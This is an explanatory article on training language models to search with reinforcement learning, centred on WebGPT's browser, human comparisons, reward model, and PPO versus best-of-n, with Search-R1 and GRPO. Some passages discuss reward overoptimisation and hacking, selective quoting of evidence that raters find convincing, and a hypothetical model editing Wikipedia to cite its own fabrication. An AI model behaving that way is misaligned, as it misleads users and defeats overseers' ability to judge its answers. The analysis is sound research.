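# Training language models to search with reinforcement learning, from WebGPT to Search-R1

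## What does it mean to train a model to search by reward?

A search agent is a language model that decides when to query a search engine, what to search for and when to answer. Developers can build one by writing instructions into its prompt, by training it to copy recorded searches, or by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, a scoring rule or a second model grades each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high grades more likely. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, trained GPT-3 to browse the web and took the reward from a model of human preferences. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead based the reward on an automatic check of the final answer, and let the model search in the middle of its reasoning.

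### Fixed retrieval and chosen retrieval

A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, where they are hard to look up or update. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds an outside store of text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Their retriever turns the question into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors match it best, and passes the top few to a second network that writes the answer. On a set of real Google queries, the system gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval reached 36.6%, even though it had 11 billion parameters and the RAG system's answer-writing network had only 400 million.

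Standard RAG retrieves once, before answering, and uses the question as the query. This works badly when the question does not contain the words that would find the evidence. *ConRAG* (2026) quotes an example from a public test set: "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" A single passage may not mention both Giles and the currency. A search agent can look up the place first and then use its name in a second query. Questions that require joining facts from several documents, like this one, are called multi-hop questions.

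*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes RAG, which retrieves once and generates once, from search agents, which determine when, where and how to search. The distinction is somewhat blurred in practice, since a prompt can also make a model that was not trained to search do so several times. Jin and colleagues object to prompting because the model has never learned which queries lead to useful results.

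### Search as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires a task to be framed as states and actions. For a search agent, the state is the question plus whatever the model has written and read so far. In each state, the model acts by issuing a query, opening a page or giving its final answer. The environment, here the search engine and its documents, responds with new text, which becomes part of the next state. The model sees only the part of the document collection it has retrieved, so it always acts on partial information.

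The model being trained is called the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given parameters $\theta$. For a language model, the smallest action is generating one token, which is a word or part of a word, so a query is a sequence of actions. One complete attempt at a question, including all its reasoning, queries, retrieved text and answer, is called a rollout or trajectory.

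For the Billy Giles question, a rollout might contain a query for the place where he died, a few passages from the search engine, a second query for that place's currency, more passages, and an answer. An outcome reward is given once, for the answer. A process reward would also grade individual steps, such as the first query. With an outcome reward alone, it is hard to determine which of perhaps several hundred tokens contributed to the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

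This framing predates WebGPT. In *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Information Seeking Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2019) hid all but the first sentence of a passage and used reinforcement learning to train an agent to uncover the rest with a Ctrl+F command and decide when to stop. In *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents*, Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues (2021) used a real search engine over Wikipedia. They compared an agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning with one trained to imitate synthetic search sessions. The imitation agent, whose network was a hundred times larger, got 44.0% of answers exactly right, compared with 32.6% for the reinforcement learning agent.

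### Learning through a search engine that passes no gradient

Neural networks ordinarily learn from gradients. For every parameter, the training software computes how a tiny change would alter the error, and then moves the parameter the helpful way. This requires an unbroken chain of smooth functions from parameter to error. RAG has such a chain, because its retriever gives passage $z$ a probability that varies smoothly with the vectors of passage and question:

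$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf{d}(z) \cdot \mathbf{q}(x)\big)$$

Lewis and colleagues could therefore use errors in the final answer to train the question encoder, without labeling which passages were the right ones.

Gradients cannot pass through a search engine. It takes a string of text and returns a list of results, and text cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount to measure the effect on that list. Commercial engines also do not expose their internals. The remaining ways to train a model to search are imitation and reinforcement learning.

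The imitation method is called behaviour cloning. People use the search tool, software records what they do, and supervised training raises the probability the model gives to each recorded action in the state where it occurred. The engine's responses are already in the recording, so no gradient has to pass through the engine. Nakano and colleagues needed this step because a model fresh from pre-training does not know the format of their browser's commands. They also doubted that cloning could make a model much better than the people it copies. Yuan and colleagues add that many routes can lead to the same answer, and recordings cover only some of them.

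Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own routes. The trick that makes this possible is short enough to show. The probability of a rollout $\tau$ is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms $P$ do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish from the gradient, and only the policy's own terms remain. The result is the policy gradient, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give in its most common form:

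$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat A_t\big]$$

Training samples some rollouts, then makes each action more likely where $\hat A_t$ is positive and less likely where it is negative, in proportion to the size of $\hat A_t$. The search engine can be a black box.

$\hat A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. Raw reward would also work in principle, but it is noisy. A success is more informative on a question the model nearly always fails than on one it already answers correctly nine times in ten. Subtracting a baseline, the expected reward, captures this difference without changing the average direction of learning. The two most common algorithms in work on search agents differ mainly in how they obtain that baseline.

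### PPO, the KL penalty and GRPO

Rollouts are expensive, so it is tempting to reuse one batch for several updates. Schulman and colleagues found that with the plain policy gradient this often causes "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares the new policy with the one that produced the rollouts. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of a token divided by the old one. PPO maximises

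$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If its advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. The minimum keeps the full penalty whenever a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unrestricted one averaged −0.39.

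PPO gets its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts future reward from a partial rollout. This is a burden for language models because, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, the value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it must learn to predict the reward at every token even though the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still carry a policy a long way from where it started. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, puts a price on that distance. In the usual PPO set-up for language models, the reward at each token becomes

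$$r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the model that training started from and $\beta$ sets the price. A token that the policy now finds twice as likely as the reference model did costs about $0.69\beta$. The penalty matters most when the reward is itself an imperfect model. It holds back overoptimisation, in which the policy pushes the measured reward up while true quality stalls or falls.

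Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value network. It draws a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The clipped objective stays, and the KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

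If the first and fourth of five rollouts on the Billy Giles question end in the right answer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.49, or about +1.22, and each failure about −0.82. If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would be +2.0 and that of each failure −0.5, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on convention. With two successes, software that divides by four instead of five when computing the standard deviation would give +1.10 and −0.73.

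Under an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. A pointless query in a successful rollout gets the same +1.22 as a useful one, and a good query in a failed rollout gets −0.82. The difference between good and pointless queries can emerge only over many rollouts.

If all five rollouts are right, or all five are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from their rewards. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it in its version of the formula.) This happens often on hard questions. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all five attempts in about 77% of groups. With 64 attempts, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, this falls to about 4%. *Reinforcement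 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that GRPO often runs with far more samples per question than PPO, and this drop helps explain why. A later variant, DAPO, filters out the uniform groups and samples more questions to replace them.

### Two sources of reward

PPO and GRPO train the model to increase whatever reward they are given, so the choice of reward largely determines how the model learns to search.

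One family of rewards comes from human preference. People compare two answers to the same question, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Its score becomes the reward. This method can grade an explanation several paragraphs long, for which no single string is correct. Nakano and colleagues chose it for that reason, after earlier work had found that automatic word-overlap scores were not meaningful for long answers. However, the reward model learns to predict only what raters approve of. If raters cannot tell a well-supported claim from a plausible one, a network trained on their choices cannot either, and it will also make errors of its own that a policy can exploit. WebGPT's answers quote web pages largely to make them easier for raters to judge.

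The other family checks the answer by rule. The simplest rule is exact match (EM):

$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the normalised answer equals a reference answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Normalising usually means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The check takes almost no compute and always scores the same answer the same way, and there is no reward model for the model to exploit. Jin and colleagues also wanted to avoid the extra compute of retraining a reward model. But exact match needs questions with short, known answers, and it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. If the reference is "pound sterling", then "sterling" scores 0 unless the data set lists it as an alias. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, scores answers against a list that includes aliases.

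Exact match also does not measure how the model reached its answer. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model guessed it, remembered it or found it by searching carefully. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. Near misses, fabrications and an honest "I don't know" all earn 0.

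### The question sets

WebGPT's training questions came overwhelmingly from ELI5, and its developers also tested it on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Search-R1 was tested on TriviaQA and the six datasets listed after it below, all of which have short answers.

- ELI5, from Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), holds 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with open questions that need answers of several sentences.
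- TruthfulQA, from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception.
- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), has 95,000 question–answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- *Natural Questions* consists of real, anonymised Google queries, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages.
- PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), has 14,000 questions about obscure facts that a model is less likely to have memorised.
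- HotpotQA, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia that require several documents.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), combines Wikipedia text with the database Wikidata; some questions ask for a paternal grandfather, say, without mentioning the father who links the two facts.
- MuSiQue, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), chains single questions into 25,000 questions of two to four steps, with filters against shortcuts that would let a model skip a step.
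- Bamboogle is a further multi-hop set, from a 2022 paper by Press and colleagues on how well language models combine facts.

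## How did WebGPT build a reward model for answers found by browsing?

Nakano and colleagues first wrote a text-only web browser that both people and GPT-3 could operate. They recorded contractors answering questions with it and used the recordings for behaviour cloning. They then had contractors compare pairs of model-written answers, and trained the reward model on these preferences.

### A browser made of text

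Microsoft's Bing search engine did the retrieval. It already indexed a large and up-to-date part of the web, so the project could concentrate on the skill of using a search engine. The browser software strips each page down to plain text, replaces images with their written descriptions, and numbers the links so that the model can refer to them. The model operates it by writing one command at a time. Nakano and colleagues list these commands:

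| Command | What the browser does |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link, with a number | Opens that link |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference, provided it is on the current page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Moves that many steps |
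| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense or End: Controversial | Stops without an answer |

If the model writes anything else, the browser ignores it but still deducts one action from the model's allowance.

At each step, the browser writes a new summary, and the model responds with the next command. The summary contains the question, the quotes collected so far, a list of past actions, the title of the current page, the scroll position, the visible text and the number of actions left. The model has no other memory of earlier steps. In one published example, a user wants to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The model has searched once, opened a page about gifts from crows, quoted a sentence from it and gone back to the search results, with 96 actions remaining.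 If the page contained a second useful fact that the model did not quote, the model would have to open the page again to recover it.

The model quotes passages both to take notes and to cite sources. When it issues the quote command, the browser searches the current page for the text, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. To save tokens, the model may give only the beginning and end of a passage. If the browser finds a match, it stores the extract with the page's title and domain name. This check stops the model from inventing a quotation, but the model can still take one out of context.

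Browsing ends when the model issues an end command, runs out of actions, or reaches the maximum total length of quotes. If the model has collected at least one quote and has not chosen to skip the question, the answering phase begins. The model receives only the question and the numbered quotes, and it writes an answer that cites the quotes by number.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a related system from DeepMind that learns to read and quote but not to search. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google unchanged and gives the language model long stretches of the resulting pages, up to 4,096 tokens. WebGPT must choose its own queries and answers from a much shorter selection of text.

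### Keeping the model away from existing answers

ELI5 questions come from a public forum, so searching for one can lead to the original thread and its answers. The browser removes search results and links that point to Reddit or Quora, a question-and-answer site. It also blocks any page that shares a 10-gram, normally a run of ten consecutive words, with the question or with the reference answer if there is one. The model gets an error message instead of the page.

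Without these blocks, a policy could probably have earned a high reward by finding the question's Reddit thread and copying the top answer, without learning to research anything. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) asked volunteers to choose between real Reddit answers and those of an earlier ELI5 system. The volunteers preferred the Reddit answer 68% of the time and the system's answer 14%. The researchers also found that at least 81% of ELI5's validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. A page that rewords the question would get past a 10-gram filter, so the blocks on whole sites matter.

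Menick and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing questions instead of pages. They dropped every ELI5 test question whose top search results linked to the forum. Search agents still run into the problem. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage: web addresses that reveal the name of a test set or the identifier of a question, pages that give away the question's context, and pages that state the answer. It argues that the third level reduces the test to looking up a stored value.

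### Demonstrations and comparisons

Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations, which are recordings of a person answering a question with the browser, and 21,548 comparisons between two answers to the same question. ELI5 supplied 92% of the demonstration questions and 98% of the comparison questions. The rest came from TriviaQA, grade-school science tests, questions written by people trying out the model, and a small set of tasks to fact-check every claim in a machine-written answer.

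A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, so collecting all the data took roughly 5,100 hours. Ten freelancers hired through Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 contractors from Surge AI provided the rest. The five most active people produced about half of it. Most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. Contractors watched a video, read a long instruction document and completed a paid trial of a few hours, during which the researchers checked their work by hand. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush.

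Contractors gave the demonstrations in a graphical version of the browser, with almost the same information and actions as the model's text version. One difference was that the researchers gave the list of past actions only to the model, because people could remember what they had done.

### How contractors compared two answers

Comparing two long answers is difficult, and vague instructions would have made the ratings inconsistent. Nakano and colleagues therefore broke the task into seven steps:

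1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they say at each level of support, and on coherence.
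7. Weigh all of this and say which answer is more useful overall.

Contractors rated each comparison on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. For most of the project, they had to complete every step in a tenth of the tasks and only the final rating in the rest.

Contractors used their own judgement for the final rating, but the instructions gave a rough order of priority. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core of the question, whether it offered other helpful information, and then coherence and citation errors. Irrelevant material mattered least, except in extreme cases. Contractors would therefore usually prefer a less helpful answer that stuck to its sources over a more helpful one that went beyond them.

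### Why "supported" instead of "true"

Contractors judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to decide whether the claim was true or do their own research.

Part of the reason is that raters often can't judge directly whether an answer is true. When Krishna and colleagues interviewed their annotators, most of whom were computer science graduate students, many said they did not know the technical topics well enough to assess whether an answer was correct. Access to Wikipedia did not solve this. Checking a claim against a quoted passage requires much less knowledge of the subject.

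Unambiguous rules are also easier to write for checking support than for checking truth. Two labellers who read the same quotes are more likely to agree than two who each do their own research and may find different sources, so training needs fewer labels to reach the same quality. A model without retrieval has no passages to show a labeller, and Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's lead developers, writes in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that giving the model retrieval made this better way of evaluating accuracy possible.

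Raters had to make difficult decisions about whether an answer was supported, and OpenAI's announcement of WebGPT lists some of them, such as what makes a source reliable and which claims are too obvious to need one. Menick and colleagues used a stricter rule for GopherCite. The quoted evidence had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true without any further information, and an answer counted as unsupported if the rater knew it was false. WebGPT, by contrast, made an exception for common knowledge. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn (2024), a student at the University of Chicago, worked through WebGPT's procedure and considered it by far the most thorough available, but found many cases ambiguous. Dunn dropped the common-knowledge category because people differ widely in what they take to be common knowledge, and some of it is wrong.

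Stricter rules do not ensure that a supported claim is true. Dunn tried requiring several reputable sources plus another found by the evaluator. The claim that scientists had "conclusively shown the existence of precognition" still passed, because an encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics could all be read as backing it. Menick and colleagues saw a similar problem in GopherCite, whose answers often had good support but were rarely truthful by TruthfulQA's standard. A quotation can be accurate even if its source is mistaken or describes a fictional world.

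### How far the labellers agreed

To measure consistency, the WebGPT researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeller do the same ones. When one person marked a tie and the other preferred an answer, they counted half an agreement. Labellers agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Random choices would give about 50%. These rates are typical for this kind of work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), whose training recipe WebGPT follows, reports that labellers comparing summaries agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and that researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

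If labellers agree 73% of the time, roughly one label in six is wrong, assuming that there are no ties, one answer in each pair is really better, and each labeller independently picks it with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$, which gives $p \approx 0.84$. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and some disagreements are differences of taste, but a reward model trained on such labels needs many of them to average out the noise.

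### From ratings to a score

The reward model starts as a copy of the behaviour-cloned model. A language model's last layer turns an internal vector into a score for every possible next token. Nakano and colleagues removed this layer and trained the network to output a single number, $r$, for a whole answer.

The number works like an Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. For answers A and B to the same question, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is

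$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to what the labeller actually chose:

$$L = -\,y \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-y)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the labeller preferred A, 0 if the labeller preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. If the labeller prefers A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller prefers B, it is about 1.31. A tie gives the average of the two, about 0.81. If the scores were equal, the loss for a tie would be only 0.69, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together, while training on a preference for A moves them further apart.

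The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Because labellers compared only answers to the same question, an answer that scores 2 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. PPO can handle this because its value function can learn what score to expect on each question, and that expected score is subtracted from the actual one.

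Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the labellers' final ratings, and treated "much better" and "better" as the same label. A large gap in scores therefore means that people would reliably prefer one answer, not that they would prefer it strongly. They also tried adding a second task, predicting some of the other annotations, such as those on support, but this did not significantly improve accuracy on held-out comparisons. GopherCite's reward model had a similar second task, predicting whether raters had judged an answer both plausible and supported, which was given the same weight in training as predicting the preference. WebGPT's detailed annotation steps may have helped mainly by making the labellers' final ratings more careful.

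The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. The answers came from models of different sizes and at different stages of training, because the researchers reused comparisons they had collected for other experiments. Each reward model was trained for only one pass through its data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4%.

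The reward model's scores also helped determine how long to train the behaviour-cloned model. The scores for that model's answers usually kept rising after its fit to held-out human demonstrations had peaked.

### The reward ignores the route

The reward model takes the question, the quotes and the answer as input, with some truncation. The input excludes the search queries, the links WebGPT followed, and the pages it read without quoting. A search can therefore raise the score only by yielding quotes, either directly or by leading to a later search that does.

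Suppose two rollouts on the question about crows end with the same quotes and the same answer, but one took four actions and the other took sixty, visiting a dozen useless pages. The reward model gives them the same score. It cannot directly reward a well-chosen query or penalise a wasteful one. For search agents, this is called an outcome reward, and PPO has to solve the credit assignment problem across the whole browsing session.

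This design follows from how people rated the answers. Labellers also worked from the answer and its references, so the browsing history would have given the reward model information that played no part in their ratings. Menick and colleagues state this reason explicitly for GopherCite. Their reward model receives the chosen quote rather than the full document, so that it has the same information as the human raters.

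Evidence that the model leaves out has no effect on the score either. If the model reads three pages that contradict its answer and quotes only a fourth that agrees, it gets the same score as if it had never read the three. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives models an incentive to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. Labellers may notice that a quoted source looks untrustworthy, but they don't see good sources that the model read and left out.

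Nakano and colleagues point out that a model could even create its own evidence if the browser let it fill in forms, for example by editing Wikipedia and then quoting the edit as a reliable-looking source. Demonstrators would not have shown it how, but reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour if the model ever happened to try it. The browser prevents this by allowing only Bing queries and existing links. The researchers considered WebGPT far too weak to get around that limit, but argued that more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof before getting access to the web, even during training.

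### Training with PPO

Reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour-cloned model and uses questions not used for cloning or for training the reward model, 90% of them from ELI5 and 10% from TriviaQA. The reward model scores the answer at the end of each episode. A KL penalty ($\beta = 0.02$) discourages the policy from diverging from the behaviour-cloned model at every token, including those in browsing commands. Such a penalty limits overoptimisation and, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output.

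The penalty was small. When training of the largest model (175 billion parameters) stopped, the log-ratios in the penalty added up to about 12 per episode on average. Multiplied by 0.02, that sum lowers the reward by 0.24 points, which equals the gap between two answers when people prefer one of them 56% of the time. Stopping early probably provided most of the protection against drifting too far. The researchers chose the stopping point for the largest model partly by having people compare answers from different points in training, and they report that early stopping could partly replace careful tuning of $\beta$.

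Each episode had a randomly chosen limit of between 20 and 100 browsing actions. The summary showed how many actions were left, so the policy could in principle learn to search differently when few remained. Because the reward did not penalize each action, this limit was the main incentive to use fewer actions.

After each browsing episode, the model completed 15 more episodes in which it only wrote an answer, using the quotes it had just collected. These extra episodes were useful because answering explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, even though it took far fewer steps. Since all 16 answers drew on the same quotes, any difference between their scores had to come from the writing, which gave the model a clear training signal with few extra steps. Nakano and colleagues found that this roughly halved the number of samples needed for the same improvement. This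 mattered because a single round of PPO, which collected a batch of episodes and updated the policy, took several hours.

As a result, PPO reinforced a browsing session for only one in 16 graded answers, so WebGPT got much more practice at writing answers from references than at finding references.

The reward model can also improve answers without PPO. In best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling, the model attempts the same question several times, and the system keeps the answer that the reward model scores highest. Each attempt can follow its own searches, so the reward model in effect chooses among several sets of references after browsing ends. Nakano and colleagues tried 4, 16 and 64 attempts per question, and this simpler method improved WebGPT's answers more than PPO did.

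## Did optimising for human approval make the answers better and truer?

Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers when the reward model selected them, but there is less evidence that this made the answers truer. Nakano and colleagues ran their main tests in 2021 on three versions that combined behaviour cloning with best-of-n sampling. The smallest had 760 million parameters and made 4 attempts per question, the middle one had 13 billion and made 16, and the largest had 175 billion and made 64. They left out PPO because it added little to best-of-n.

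### WebGPT against people

In one test, contractors compared the largest WebGPT model's answers to new ELI5 questions with answers by the people who had recorded the demonstrations. Using the same detailed procedure as before, they preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that only copied the demonstrators should score about 50%, so Nakano and colleagues concluded that human feedback was essential. They also mentioned that the lead may have another explanation, since a model trained on many people's work may be less erratic than any one of them. OpenAI's announcement describes the two sets of answers as similar in factual accuracy, so WebGPT's small lead probably came from other qualities, such as usefulness or coherence.

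The other test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. The researchers removed all citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors, who received only short instructions. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The earlier ELI5 system from Krishna and colleagues had won 23% of such comparisons, but it used much less compute than even the smallest WebGPT.

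Nakano and colleagues put less weight on the 69% win rate against Reddit answers than on the 56%. Without references, contractors found it hard to judge accuracy, even with a search engine. They could often have guessed which answer was WebGPT's, because its style differs from that of Reddit users. Many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers, and people who post there want original, simple explanations, which the contractors were not judging. Beating a Reddit answer therefore does not necessarily mean that WebGPT would beat a careful human researcher.

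### Truthfulness, and how much of it came from browsing

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the largest WebGPT version's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. All three WebGPT versions beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people. With a prompt designed to make it helpful, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, which counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Its share of true and informative answers also grew with model size, while GPT-3's did not.

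The comparison was a little uneven because people graded WebGPT's answers, while an automatic metric graded GPT-3's. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. This left 74 answers empty, about 3% of the total, and these counted as true.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from human approval, because WebGPT had access to the web and GPT-3 did not. Nakano and colleagues did not test a cloned model without best-of-n on TruthfulQA, but they did test one on TriviaQA, using a second copy of GPT-3 to extract a short answer from WebGPT's long one. GPT-3 gave exactly the right answer 58.7% of the time alone and 69.5% of the time with the cloned model's research. On questions that did not overlap with the training set, the score rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. Browsing learned from demonstrations can evidently make answers more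 accurate without a reward model.

The researchers give two reasons WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions than GPT-3: Bing filters out some unreliable sites, and the instructions to contractors favoured reliable sources. Only the second works through human approval. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT said that you might cut yourself. But neither safeguard was fully effective. When asked whether dreaming and wishing lead to success, WebGPT quoted an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

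### Why picking the best of 64 beat PPO

Nakano and colleagues compared both ways of using the reward model with the cloned 175-billion-parameter model. Contractors preferred the best of 64 answers to the cloned model's 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers 58% of the time. Those rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points, so the gain from PPO was roughly equal to that from two and a half doublings. Combining PPO with best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone.

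PPO's advantage had looked larger at first. Much of it disappeared when the researchers chose the cloned model's training length and sampling temperature more carefully.

They suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better:

- It uses more compute for each question, and many attempts may help for that reason alone.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model judges what it found afterwards.
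- Most of the answers used to train the reward model came from cloned models and best-of-n sampling. Its scores may therefore be less reliable for the kinds of answers that PPO produces.
- PPO has many settings to tune, and best-of-n has almost none.

The third reason concerns overoptimisation, and it may also explain why combining the methods helped so little, since both push up the same imperfect score. PPO also makes the policy's outputs less varied, so 64 attempts by a PPO model offer less to choose from. However, best-of-64 requires 64 browsing sessions for every question, while PPO uses most of its compute in training. The researchers found PPO useful when compute at answering time was limited.

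The KL divergence gives a rough idea of how far each method moved from the cloned model. For best-of-n it is at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.2 for 64 attempts. The PPO model had reached about 12 when training stopped. This does not mean that PPO had exploited the reward model four times as much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured both methods with a "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning had both improved and overoptimised less than best-of-n. The relationship between the measured score and the gold score was similar for the two methods. A KL penalty also brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance, which is consistent with WebGPT's reliance on stopping early.

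Best-of-n can overoptimise too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem as true reward falling beyond a threshold while the proxy reward keeps rising. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe best-of-n as still widely used and vulnerable to this problem, and propose a variant that provably removes it.

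### Predicting whether more attempts will help

Asking people to judge the results for every value of $n$ would have been expensive, so Nakano and colleagues trained a second, "validation" reward model on separate comparisons. The original reward model chooses an answer, and the validation model scores it. If the original model chooses an answer because of a quirk in its training, the validation model may not share that quirk.

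The obvious way to estimate the result for $n = 64$ is to draw 64 answers, pick one, grade it, and repeat many times. This wastes most of the answers. The researchers instead drew $N$ answers once and averaged over every possible group of $n$ among them. There is a shortcut that avoids listing the groups. Sort the answers by the original model's score, from lowest ($S_1$) to highest ($S_N$). Answer $S_i$ wins a group only if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ answers below it. The share of groups that it wins is therefore

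$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The estimate is the average of the validation model's scores, with each answer weighted by its $w_i$.

With four answers and groups of two, there are six possible groups. The lowest-ranked answer never wins, the second-lowest wins one group, the third wins two and the top answer wins three. Their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose the validation model gives the four answers, in the same order, scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. The same four answers then yield an estimate for every $n$ up to 4:

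| Attempts ($n$) | Weights, lowest-ranked answer first | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.70 |
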